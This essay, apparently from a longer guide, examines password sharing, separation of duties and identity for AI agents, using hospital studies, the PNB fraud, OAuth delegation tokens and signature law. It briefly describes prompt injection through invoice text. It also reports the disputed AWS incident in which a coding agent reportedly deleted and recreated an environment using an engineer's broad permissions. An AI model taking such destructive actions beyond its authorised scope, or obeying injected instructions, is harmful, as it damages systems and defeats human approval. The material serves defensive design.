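The 73.6% is a poor guide to medical staff in general, because people chose whether to respond. Among everyone who saw the survey, the true share could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the 2,200 people who ignored it had ever received a colleague's login, to 97%, if all of them had. The question also covered a whole career, so a senior doctor may have been remembering an internship. Some press reports presented the result as the share of staff who had *used* a colleague's login, but receiving a password doesn't mean using it. The share who *lend* their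 logins could be much smaller, since one doctor can share a login with a whole ward.

The answers about reasons are more useful to someone designing a workflow. Two reasons varied sharply by role:

| Role when given the login | "I had no account" | Same answer, everyone else | "My permissions were too narrow" | Same answer, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
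| Interns | 83% | 33% | 69% | 24% |
| Nurses | 10% | 61% | 15% | 45% |

Hassidim and colleagues suggest that medical students in Israel use other people's credentials because they start work before they have an account. The students may move to a new department every week, and registering them takes a long time. During understaffed on-call hours, doctors also pass tasks to juniors whose permissions do not cover the work. Nurses' duties are more precisely defined, so it is easier to give them matching permissions, and they can refer anything else to a doctor. This interpretation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Respondents could select several roles, so the survey could not link a reason to the career stage at which it applied.

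Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021) got a very different picture from a Dutch hospital. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* examines how one department got round the rules of its records system two years after introducing it. The researchers interviewed 17 people and watched six users for about an hour each. They never saw anyone share a login. Most interviewees denied doing it and none of the doctors admitted to it, but five members of the support team said it happened.

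Boonstra and colleagues think doctors may have been reluctant to admit deliberately breaching confidentiality, and the support staff's accounts give reason to doubt the denials. The two studies took place in different countries, so the gap between their findings does not measure how much people conceal in interviews. Still, a company that only asks its approvers whether they share logins will probably hear that they don't, even if they do.

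The Dutch interviewees gave a lack of time and of nearby computers as the main reasons for sharing. These reasons differ from those in the Israeli survey, and creating more accounts would not address them. A doctor with an account and the necessary permissions can still be away from a computer when a nurse calls about a prescription.

### Offices and AI tools

There is less research on ordinary workplaces. *Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) traces many of the difficulties people have with shared accounts at work to designs that assume each account has a single user. The study included a survey with 288 responses from two online platforms (Faklaris, 2021, *Account sharing sheds light on social cybersecurity*). People sign up to these platforms to answer surveys or do small paid tasks, so the results may not represent office workers in general.

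People sometimes share passwords because the software requires it. *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information*, a study of clinical trials, describes file formats that allow only one password per document, so everyone who needs the document must know the same password. The trial sites often had no formal process for changing credentials when someone left.

A shared password can also expose accounts that nobody meant to share. In *Understanding How People Share Passwords*, a survey of 300 US users, almost a third used one of their personal passwords, or a variant of it, on a shared account. If Omar does the same, Dana may be able to work out his email password.

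Recent surveys about AI tools cover a related habit, skipping an approval that takes too long or seems unclear. In a 2026 survey by the security vendor Delinea, 76% of employees had at some point bypassed formal approval to use AI tools on work systems, according to Help Net Security. Most employees knew they needed approval to give such tools access to company data, so ignorance of the rule cannot be the main explanation. Pressure may be part of it, since 60% had felt pressured to use AI tools with sensitive information without knowing whether they were allowed to.

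Okta, which sells login and identity software, reports a lower figure in *AI Agents at Work 2026*. In its survey, 52% of employees admit to using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts. The survey also suggests that executives overestimate how well staff understand the rules. Among executives, 65% call their company's AI policies "very clear", while 57% of knowledge workers find them unclear, hard to find or non-existent.

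Both vendors' figures suggest that many employees will bypass an approval step even when they know it exists, although neither figure counts borrowed sign-offs.

### The Punjab National Bank case

In early 2018, India's Punjab National Bank (PNB) reported a fraud at its Brady House branch in Mumbai. Prosecutors allege that staff there issued letters of undertaking to the jeweller Nirav Modi's companies without the required security. In these letters, PNB guaranteed loans from other banks. The *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025) of the Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai, gives the prosecution's total as 1,214 letters, worth about $3.73 billion, issued between 2011 and 2017.

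PNB sent the letters over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to send one another instructions. One person was supposed to enter each message and another to approve it. According to Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), a Reuters report based on court documents and interviews with bank executives, the branch's deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, allegedly had passwords that let him do both, and in some cases a junior colleague could too. A senior PNB executive told Reuters that password sharing was not best practice but happened in the daily rush: "You do somebody else's work, somebody else does your work."

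If this account is right, the bank's software treated one person as two users, just as it would with Dana and Omar. But Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018), an agency report from the same day, gives a different account. In that version, Shetty told investigators that he obtained a high-level password without authorisation and passed it on to others, including directors of Modi's company. At least one credential was then taken rather than lent, so making it easier to appoint a deputy would not have helped.

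The junior colleague, Manoj Kharat, gives a third account. He says he only typed the messages and that Shetty verified and approved them, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-PNB clerk seeks discharge in ₹13,700-crore Nirav Modi fraud case*. If so, two people did take part, but separate passwords would not have helped, because the approver was the alleged fraudster and the typist took orders from him. The Central Bureau of Investigation, which is prosecuting the case, maintains that Kharat knew the transactions were illegal, according to *PNB Fraud Case* (Shah Joshi, 2026).

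The main charges are still allegations. Modi has denied wrongdoing, and Shetty's lawyer has said his client is not guilty. Shetty has been on bail since 2024, according to The Indian Express' *Assets 577% above income*.

The bank's other failures are better documented than its password sharing. Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) describes a 162-page report by PNB's investigators, which Reuters obtained. Shetty should have needed a superior's approval for amounts above 2.5 million rupees, but somebody had given him unlimited powers. Bank policy was to move officers after three years, but he stayed for seven despite three transfer orders.

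SWIFT was not linked to the bank's internal accounts, so staff were supposed to compare the two by hand every day. The branch did not do this, and the investigators concluded that this check alone would have exposed the fraud at the start. The regional office received only two of the 12 monthly reports due in one year but still certified the branch as compliant.

Omar's company can learn more from that missing comparison than from the disputed passwords. Someone other than Dana and Omar should regularly compare the bank statement with the invoices and approvals. This can reveal a payment that has no genuine invoice, no matter who signed for it or which password they used. The check happens after the money has gone, so it limits a fraud rather than preventing it.

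### Matching the remedy to the reason

Creating accounts faster helps people who have work to do but no login. If a student spends five days in a hospital department and the account takes three days to arrive, they need someone else's login for most of their stay. The hospital could create the account before the student arrives and have it expire when the rotation ends. Creating accounts faster carries little risk if each account has only the rights the job requires.

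**Wider permissions** need more care. Interns who regularly order tests on a doctor's behalf should probably be allowed to order them under their own names. Letting Dana approve payments she has checked would also stop her from borrowing Omar's login, but it would abolish the separation of duties. PNB's unlimited approval powers are an extreme example of permissions that are too wide.

**Named deputies** suit an approver's planned absence, as long as appointing one is not too much trouble. Many hospitals similarly let patients give a relative separate access to their records through an online portal, but *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* describes registration procedures so limited or onerous that people bypass them. Staff in *Users' perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access* approved of separate access and thought it wrong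 to log in under another person's name, but agreeing on the principle is not enough if the form is too long. Omar's company could choose Lena in advance as his regular deputy, so that the finance director only has to confirm the dates.

**Emergency access** covers cases nobody planned for. Hassidim and colleagues propose that every role in a records system include an option to take one action with maximum privileges. Using it would automatically inform a senior doctor or security officer. A junior doctor could then act in an emergency under their own name. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* notes that security specialists call this "break-glass" access, after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm.

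This keeps the evidence accurate and gives the person authority to act, but the second check happens only afterwards. That can be acceptable in a hospital, where waiting may harm a patient. Supplier payments are rarely so urgent. At 10% annual interest, paying a €10,000 invoice a week late costs about €19. A single action with maximum privileges could also send a million euros to a fraudster, and an alert would not bring the money back. A payments office therefore needs a much narrower emergency right than a hospital does.

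The alerts also have to be rare. A nurse in the Dutch study said warnings popped up so often that she hardly noticed them any more. A finance director who gets five emergency alerts a day will probably start to ignore them too. If the same emergency comes up every month, the company should solve it with a permanent role or another deputy.

**Sanctions** make sharing riskier but don't change the work that led to it. Hassidim and colleagues point out that sharing a medical login already breaks security rules and can even be a serious crime. Some of their respondents still shared logins, although the survey cannot show how many more would have done so without the rules. Enforcement may be weak in ordinary offices. In Beyond Identity's *Password Sharing at Work*, an undated survey by a company that sells password-free login, over half of respondents said that their employer did not punish password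 sharing.

Harsh penalties also make interviews and surveys less reliable, because people have more to hide. The company can reduce this by promising not to punish past sharing that staff report by a set date, unless they used it for fraud. After that date, penalties are fairer if staff have a workable alternative to sharing.

### Whether stricter login makes sharing worse

Hassidim and colleagues warn that smart cards and fingerprint readers can drive staff to break more rules. Staff can leave a card for a colleague, just as they can share a password. Fingerprints are harder to lend, but staff who cannot log in may go back to paper, where information gets lost.

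Their survey did not compare hospitals with different kinds of login, so it cannot confirm this, but the argument can still be examined. People tend to borrow a login when the proper route takes more time and trouble than borrowing does. Stricter login usually makes borrowing harder, but its effect on sharing also depends on how much easier or harder it makes the proper route.

An intern who has to wait three days for an account will probably keep sharing a colleague's credentials much as before if the hospital introduces smart cards, because fetching the colleague's card is only slightly inconvenient and waiting is far worse. If the hospital uses fingerprints instead, the intern may write orders on paper or ask a doctor to log in and leave the screen open. The logs would then show less sharing, even though interns still had to wait for accounts.

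Sharing can increase when stricter login slows people who already have access. If each approval takes Omar ten seconds longer, his 2,000 monthly approvals take an extra five and a half hours. He then has more reason to hand the job to Dana, along with whatever device the login requires. Management may also stop supporting slow controls. According to Delinea, 90% of organisations pressure their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI.

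Stricter login should reduce sharing when the proper route is already easy and the new method does not slow it down. Once Lena can approve payments under her own name, Omar gains nothing by lending Dana his login. If his login also requires a passkey on the phone he takes on holiday, it becomes difficult to lend. The warning is therefore plausible for an organisation that tightens login before fixing the reasons for sharing, but much less plausible for one that fixes them first. A company could test this by introducing the new login in one office and comparing that office with a similar one, counting both shared logins and work people do outside the system.

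### What Omar's company should change

The finance director starts by asking Omar and Dana what happened, after promising that neither will be punished for an honest answer. Omar says that two suppliers had threatened to stop deliveries the last time he was away, and that he did not know how to appoint a deputy. Dana adds that she also uses his login at the end of most months, when he is in meetings all day and invoices are due, which the director could not have learned from the leave calendar.

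Both of them have accounts, and Dana's permissions are as narrow as they should be. The problem is that only one person can approve payments, and he is sometimes unavailable. Lena's July appointment covers his leave but not the last days of each month. The company can move the payment deadline forward by two days, keep an hour free in Omar's calendar, or let Lena approve payments at month-end as well. The first two take almost no effort, so it makes sense to try them before taking more of Lena's time.

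For true emergencies, the finance director gives the operations manager a limited right to approve payments when Omar, Lena and she herself are all unreachable. The operations manager:

- uses her own login and may not approve anything that she ordered, entered or checked;
- may approve one payment at a time, up to €5,000, and only to a bank account that the company has paid before;
- must give a reason, which the system sends to the finance director at once, together with the invoice;
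- has to wait two hours before the bank receives the payment, so that someone who sees the alert can still stop it.

Omar also changes his password straight away, because Dana still knows it, and changes any similar passwords he has used elsewhere. The company introduces the stricter login only after the new arrangements have worked for a month or two. From then on, both the lender and the borrower of a login face consequences.

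Three months later, the finance director checks the logs for approvals made in Omar's name while he was on leave or in long meetings. She also counts late payments and asks the clerks again how they handle urgent invoices. If the logs show no such approvals but suppliers are waiting longer to be paid, the pressure that led Omar to share his password is still there, and someone will probably find another way around the approval step.

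## Giving software its own identity

Lena can stand in for Omar because she has her own login and her own authority. Software needs its own too. Suppose the company replaces the program that proposes payments with an agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and enters a proposal for each one. The agent needs an account on the payments system, and Dana offers hers because IT takes a week to create a new one and hers already has all the access the agent needs.

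The agent needs only Dana's permissions to read invoices and enter proposals, but it gets all her permissions. Dana can also mark proposals as checked, edit suppliers' contact details and read the finance department's mailbox, so the agent can too. If it marks its own proposals as checked, the payments system wrongly records that Dana checked them. And if Omar once gave the agent his login to clear a backlog, it can propose, check and approve a payment, and the record will show only a clerk and a manager.

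A shared account also makes the agent hard to remove. The company can't suspend the agent without locking Dana out. If Dana resigns, closing her account stops the supplier payments, so someone will probably leave the account open after she leaves.

Giving software its own account solves most of these problems. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that agents should have an identity distinct from both human users and ordinary software services, and should act only when a user has delegated something to them. Requiring delegation matters because an agent with its own account may have powers that the person instructing it lacks.

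### The confused deputy

Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into code a machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

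Hardy considers having the compiler check file names against a list of forbidden names, but someone would have to update the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared. He argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using.

The payment agent can end up in the same position. Suppose the company gives it an account that can change suppliers' bank details, because it sometimes has to correct a digit. Dana is not allowed to change them herself, but she can ask the agent to change an account number. The payments system checks only the agent's account and allows the change. The log correctly records that the agent made the change, but Dana has bypassed a limit on her authority.

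An outsider can try the same trick by hiding an instruction to the agent in the text of an invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted content. The paper notes that a single action may involve four parties: the user who made the request, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. A service that checks only the credential cannot identify the other parties.

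Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise a program to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody could give it a capability for the billing file without already having one.

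A payments office can use this idea without rebuilding its computers. The agent sends proof of whom it is acting for with each request, and the payments system allows the action only if both that person and the agent are allowed to take it. Dana's request to change the bank details then fails. An injected instruction to propose a payment to a fraudster would still succeed, because Dana and the agent are both allowed to propose payments. The company therefore has to limit the agent's rights and prevent it from using Omar's approval.

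### How an agent gets a token for someone else's work

The token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues offers a way to pass on that proof. A token, in this setting, is a signed piece of data that a login server issues and that other systems accept as evidence of access. For the payment agent, an exchange could work like this:

1. Dana logs in, and the company's login server issues a token that identifies her. The standard calls this the subject token. It can include a field named "may_act", which lists the agent as a party that may act for her.
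2. The agent proves its own identity with a credential that only it holds, and receives an actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the login server and asks for a new one. It specifies which system it wants to use and which rights it needs there.
4. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy, and either issues the new token or refuses.
5. The agent presents the new token to the payments system, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the rights before it does anything.

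The standard leaves several choices to the company. If the agent sends only Dana's token in step 3, the result can only be impersonation, because the server has no second identity to include. Even if the agent also sends its own token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. An administrator should therefore inspect a few of the tokens the server issues.

The new token's rights, called its scope in the standard, can be narrower than Dana's own. A request that covers several systems can easily become too broad, because every right applies at every system. If the agent requests two rights at three systems, it gets six combinations, some of which it probably doesn't need. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

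Short expiry times matter because the exchange does not tie the new token to the old one. If an administrator cancels Dana's token at 10:00, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. Tokens in the standard's examples last either a minute or an hour. An agent that enters one proposal a second could submit 3,600 in an hour but only 300 in five minutes. Capping the number of operations would limit the damage more directly. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends such a cap for agents that work fast. With a cap of 50 proposals per token, a faulty or hijacked agent has to return to the server after the fiftieth.

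Some agents have to work while their user is away. The standard lets the server issue these agents a refresh token, which they can use to get new access after the original credential expires. This helps with invoices that arrive overnight, but it again creates the problem of access that continues after the person is no longer involved. The company can set an end date for that access, as it did for Lena's appointment.

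### Two tokens and two log lines

Suppose that the agent proposes payment 4471 on 14 July. If it impersonates Dana, its token might look like this, with readable names and without the technical fields that identify the issuer:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "payments-system",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.propose",
  "exp": 1784024100
}
```

The "sub" field names the subject, whose rights the token conveys. "aud" is the audience, the system that should accept the token, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:15 UTC. The payments system writes:

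```
2026-07-14 10:12:08 UTC  user=dana  action=propose  payment=4471
```

If Dana delegates the task instead, the token has one more field:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" },
  "aud": "payments-system",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.propose",
  "exp": 1784024100
}
```

The "act" field names the actor, and the payments system can now write:

```
2026-07-14 10:12:08 UTC  user=dana  actor=payment-agent  action=propose  payment=4471
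```

Both tokens have the same scope and expiry, because the standard lets a server restrict impersonation as tightly as delegation. Impersonation with a narrow token is much safer than giving the agent Dana's password, but only the delegated token lets the payments system distinguish Dana's work from the agent's.

The payments system writes the longer log line only if someone configures it to read and store the "act" field. Otherwise, it writes the same line in both cases. According to South, services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own.

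Many companies would struggle to produce the longer line. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 28% of organisations said they could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The figure is self-reported, and Strata Identity, which commissioned the survey, sells identity software and benefits if companies worry about this. The result is not far from the 36% in Delinea's survey who could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data, though the surveys asked different questions.

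The "act" field can also protect the approval step. Omar's company can configure the payments system to reject any approval whose token names an actor, so that an agent can propose payments for someone but never approve them. An impersonation token would get past this rule because it has no "act" field, so the login server must also leave the right to approve out of any token it issues by exchange. Neither rule helps if the agent can log in as Omar with his password. Guarding against this requires a login that software cannot use and a signature that covers one particular payment.

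### Agents that call other agents

The payment agent may pass part of its work to another program, such as one that looks up whether a bank account belongs to the supplier. The lookup agent can exchange the token it receives for a new one, in which the actors are nested:

```
"act": { "sub": "lookup-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" } }
```

The outermost name is the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside. The subject is still Dana. An investigator can read the whole chain from a single token if each server added its step.

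The chain helps with investigations more than with access control. Under the standard, the receiving system may base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and earlier actors are listed only for information. If the company distrusts an agent, the login server has to refuse the exchange, because the company cannot rely on the bank-account database to reject requests that passed through that agent.

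Nesting also doesn't ensure that rights shrink as work moves down the chain. The lookup agent needs to read one bank record and has no reason to propose payments, but somebody has to write that limit into the login server's policy. South also describes tokens that an agent can narrow before passing them on, without contacting a server. These save time, but if Dana withdraws the first agent's access, there is no obvious way to notify everyone further down the chain, a problem South calls largely unsolved.

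Ibrahim and Li object to a more basic feature of tokens, which is that the server fixes their contents when it issues them. If Dana allows the agent to work only inside the company network, a token issued at 10:10 does not change when the agent leaves the network at 10:12. Ibrahim and Li propose that the service evaluate the delegation and its conditions at every request. This would be more precise than waiting for a token to expire, but the company would need an authorisation system that can look up the current state each time.

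Tokens that last five minutes probably solve most of the problem for one agent, one login server and one payments system. South likewise considers existing methods adequate for agents that use several tools within one organisation while their user is present. The problem is harder when agents work alone for days, pass tasks to other agents or use another company's systems.

### What an outsider can verify

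Omar's company can look up its own agents, but its bank cannot. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out what such an outsider should be able to verify:

- that it is dealing with an AI agent;
- that the agent acts for a specific human user;
- that the agent has the permissions it needs for the specific action.

Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, much as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two, specifies what the agent may do and until when, and carries the user's digital signature. In the token-exchange standard, by contrast, the login server issues the token that identifies both the user and the agent, and the user does not have to sign anything.

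With these tokens, the bank could see that Dana has allowed an agent to read the company's statements but not to transfer money. The bank would still have to check with the company whether Dana may delegate that access. Valid tokens also don't show that the agent understood her. South and colleagues recommend formal limits on the files, accounts and tools an agent can reach, because plain-language instructions are too ambiguous to enforce on their own. A user could write the limits in plain language and have a model translate them into formal rules, as long as the user reviews the rules before they take effect.

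This design is still a proposal, and Zhou and Zhang (2026) list it as one in their survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They find that two common agent protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to one another), standardise how the parties identify themselves but define permissions only coarsely.

Even the "act" field needs more work. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, so systems represent them differently. A company that buys its login server and payments system from different vendors should test whether the payments system correctly reads the actor information in the login server's tokens.

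Government agencies have also taken up the subject. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards to software agents, and asked the public for comments. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in other countries issued joint guidance on agents the same year. These documents differ in how much a designer can rely on them:

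| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | Published internet standard, January 2020 |
| Consistent format for actors (McGuinness) | One author's draft of April 2026, due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed |
| Delegation tokens signed by the user (South and colleagues) | Research proposal |
| OpenID Foundation white paper (South) | Recommendations |
| NIST concept paper | Outline of a possible project |
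| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Advice, not a technical standard |

A company that needs a solution now can build on token exchange, but it should expect to replace anything it adds for agents as the drafts mature.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows what can happen when an agent works with an engineer's permissions, although Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported the incident two months later, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

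The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder, they said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Gizmodo, also summarising the report, writes that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes. This time, Kiro was treated as an extension of the engineer running it and had the same permissions, so it could make the change without a second approval.

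Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It argues the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. Amazon also calls the newspaper's report of a second outage entirely false. In its statement, Amazon does not mention a deletion or say how long the interruption lasted.

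Both sides agree that a customer-facing service failed in December and that the engineer had unusually broad permissions. Their explanations could both be true. The role determined what could be deleted, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent then chose to delete it. Whoever is to blame, a narrower role for the agent could have prevented the outage under either explanation.

Kiro's default of asking first would not have replaced the missing second approval, which has to come from someone other than the engineer who assigned the task. The agent presumably asks that same engineer, who may share whatever misunderstanding led to the problem.

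Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, the right to change systems that customers are using. The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If an agent can be the peer, or if an engineer can review a change that their own agent proposed, the engineer could satisfy the new rule without involving a second person.

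### When developers approve their own agent's code

Software teams face this problem every day. On GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code, developers propose changes in pull requests. Many teams require a colleague to approve each pull request before it becomes part of the product, and GitHub does not let authors approve their own.

Suppose a developer, Priya, asks an agent to write a change. The agent opens the pull request from its own account, and Priya reads and approves it. GitHub records an author and a different reviewer, but only one human was involved.

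Giving the agent its own identity created this gap. If the agent had impersonated Priya, the rule against approving one's own work would have stopped her from approving the change. A separate account therefore needs a record of whom the agent worked for, and the approval rule has to use that record. The subject of the token used to make a change should not count as an independent reviewer of that change, even if the token lists someone else as the actor.

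GitHub applied this principle when it launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025. The developer who asked Copilot for a pull request could not approve it. Companies should check that the rule still works in their repositories, since GitHub can change it and it may not cover other vendors' agents. They can test this in a few minutes by asking the agent for a trivial change, approving it from the same developer's account, and seeing whether GitHub allows the merge.

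Priya's review is a second look at code the agent wrote, and she may well catch its mistakes. But she wrote the request, so if she misunderstood what the product should do, the code may repeat her misunderstanding. She could also request a malicious change and approve it alone, which the separation of duties should prevent.

A colleague's review is worth having even if it is far from independent. With the 20% miss rate and dependence of 0.5 from the example of Dana and Omar, a colleague would still catch 40% of the faulty changes that get past Priya. Priya's approval is probably enough for a spelling correction on a help page, but when code moves money, the errors a second review can prevent justify the extra work.

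The same reasoning applies in the payments office. Dana may check her agent's proposals and will catch some of its errors, but the company should not treat her and her agent as two independent parties. Omar or Lena still has to approve the payment.

### Systems that know only human accounts

Many older systems do not support actors or delegated tokens. They were designed for a person to type in a username and password. A company with such a payments system can put a gateway in front of it. The gateway is a program that receives the agent's requests and passes on the permitted ones. South suggests letting the gateway inspect the agent's token and exchange it for the simpler credential that the old system accepts.

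At Omar's company, the gateway would check that the token names Dana and the agent, that it has not expired, and that the request is for a new proposal. It would then log in to the old payments system with an account reserved for this purpose and enter the proposal. That system's log would show only the gateway's account, so the gateway would have to record Dana, the agent and the payment number in its own log. An auditor could then match the two logs by payment number.

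The gateway must be the only way into the old system. If the agent has that system's password, it can bypass the gateway and its checks. Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that, for this reason, keep passwords and keys with an intermediary without giving them to the agent.

A small company that cannot build a gateway can still create a separate user called "Payment agent", even if the old system requires a first name, a surname and an employee number. This separates the agent's actions from everyone else's, though it does not show whom the agent was working for. The account should not be able to approve payments. If the only suitable role is "clerk", which can also mark proposals as checked, the company can run a daily report of checks made by the agent's account and have a person redo them before Omar sees the payments.

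Agents that operate a browser are more difficult because they click and type in the same windows as a person, and so bypass controls that companies have built for programs. If the payment agent uses the browser in which Dana is logged in, the payments system receives the same clicks it would receive from her. South considers the two nearly impossible to tell apart. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let an agent's requests carry a cryptographic signature, but the signature identifies the company that runs the agent platform and does not establish that Dana authorised a particular payment. For now, Dana's company should run such an agent in its own browser session, under its own account, on a machine where nobody else is logged in.

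Someone also has to close each separate account when the company stops using the agent. South recommends deleting the agent's identity and removing it from every system that granted it access, because an agent that is still registered may be able to obtain new tokens after the company cancels its current ones. At Omar's company, this would mean removing the agent from the gateway, the payments system and any "may_act" field that still lists it. The finance director can make one person the owner of each software account and choose a new owner before that person leaves.

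## Tying an approval to one person and one action

Once the agent has its own account, the log shows which proposals came from software. The company still needs to know whether Omar himself gave each approval recorded under his name, and whether he approved the exact payment that was sent. An approval step can get one of these right and the other wrong. If Dana signs with Omar's login, the right payment goes out, but the log names Omar as the approver. Omar may also approve a payment of €4,800 himself, and a program may then send €48,000.

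Identity binding is a technical and organisational link that lets only the named person give an approval. Action binding makes an approval valid for only one exact action, such as a specific payment.

### How easily each credential changes hands

The two features of a credential that matter most for an approval step are how hard it is to lend and whether software on the approver's computer could use it without him.

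| Credential | How Omar could lend it | Could software on his computer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | He tells Dana, who can use it until he changes it | Yes, once he has typed or saved it there |
| One-time code | He reads out a fresh code for each login, or shares the secret that generates the codes | Yes, if the codes or the secret reach that computer |
| Smart card with a PIN | He hands over both, and cannot log in himself meanwhile | Often, while the unlocked card is in the reader |
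| Passkey on his phone | He hands over the phone and its unlock code | Not unless someone confirms on the phone |
| Fingerprint or face | He touches the sensor for Dana, or registers her finger on his device | It cannot supply the fingerprint, but it can act in a session that he opened with one |

If each login needs a one-time code from Omar's phone as well as his password, he has to read Dana a code every working day. If each payment needs a code, he has to read out 2,000 and may as well approve the payments himself.

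Some details can undo these differences. Certain password managers copy passkeys to all of a person's devices and let the owner share them, so the company should insist on passkeys that stay on one device. A fingerprint usually just unlocks a key on the phone, and the payments system never receives the fingerprint, so if Omar registers Dana's finger on his phone, the system cannot distinguish her touch from his.

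Whether a credential protects against a software agent depends on where the credential is. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) notes that a passkey on the agent's own machine, or a code secret that the agent can read, gives no independent protection against the agent. Security specialists would still usually classify both as something Omar possesses.

The timing of the passkey check also matters. If Omar uses his passkey only to log in, software running in his browser can click "approve" until he logs out. Vuppala, writing in Biometric Update, accepts a signed-in session for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that also verifies that a live person is present. For supplier payments, that means asking Omar to confirm on his phone each time he approves a payment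 or a batch.

### Two legal models of a personal signature

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had detailed rules on this since 1997. They are set out in 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), which is available in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The rules apply to electronic records that FDA regulations require, such as those of drug manufacturers. They do not cover Omar's payments, but they are a useful model.

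Part 11 requires each electronic signature to be unique to one individual and prohibits anyone else from reusing it or having it reassigned to them. The organisation must verify a person's identity before issuing the signature. If Dana registers her own phone under Omar's name, every later check will attribute her approvals to Omar. The same can happen when a help desk registers a replacement for a phone Omar has supposedly lost.

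The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. At Omar's company, Dana's signature would mean "checked against the invoice", Omar's "approved", and Lena's "approved as deputy for Omar". The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it to another record "by ordinary means".

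Signatures without biometrics need at least two components, such as a user name and a password. If someone signs several records in one sitting, the first signature requires all the components and each later one requires at least one. Omar would therefore have to enter at least one component for every payment, even in an open session.

Part 11 also requires that any attempt to use another person's signature take "collaboration of two or more individuals". A password on a sticky note fails this test, because Dana could use it alone. Lending a password always involves two people, so this test doesn't prohibit it, but a separate clause does by allowing only the genuine owner to use the signature. The rule was also written when only people borrowed passwords. An agent that has stored Omar's password can sign without anyone's collaboration, so a company that adopts the rule should apply it to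 software too.

The EU's model is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS. Article 26 describes an "advanced" electronic signature, which must:

- be uniquely linked to the signatory;
- be capable of identifying the signatory;
- be created with data that the signatory can, "with a high level of confidence", use under their sole control;
- be linked to the signed data so that any later change is detectable.

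The data in the third requirement is usually a cryptographic key. A key in Omar's phone can be under his sole control, unlike a password that Dana also knows. The requirement is that he *can* keep the key to himself, so the technology may still have met the standard even if he chooses to hand over the phone and its code.

The fourth requirement does more to tie a signature to a specific action than Part 11's rule on linking. Part 11 stops someone from moving a signature to another record, while eIDAS requires that changes to the signed record be detectable. But Article 26 does not specify what the signatory must see before signing. If the screen shows €4,800 and the software submits €48,000 for signing, the signature is valid for €48,000.

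### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law covers what the payer sees as well as what the payer approves. The rule is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), the European Commission's technical standards for banks and other payment providers. For an online payment, the provider normally has to check at least two of three things: something only the payer knows, something only the payer has, and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once.

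For remote payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking:

1. The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The provider accepts the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
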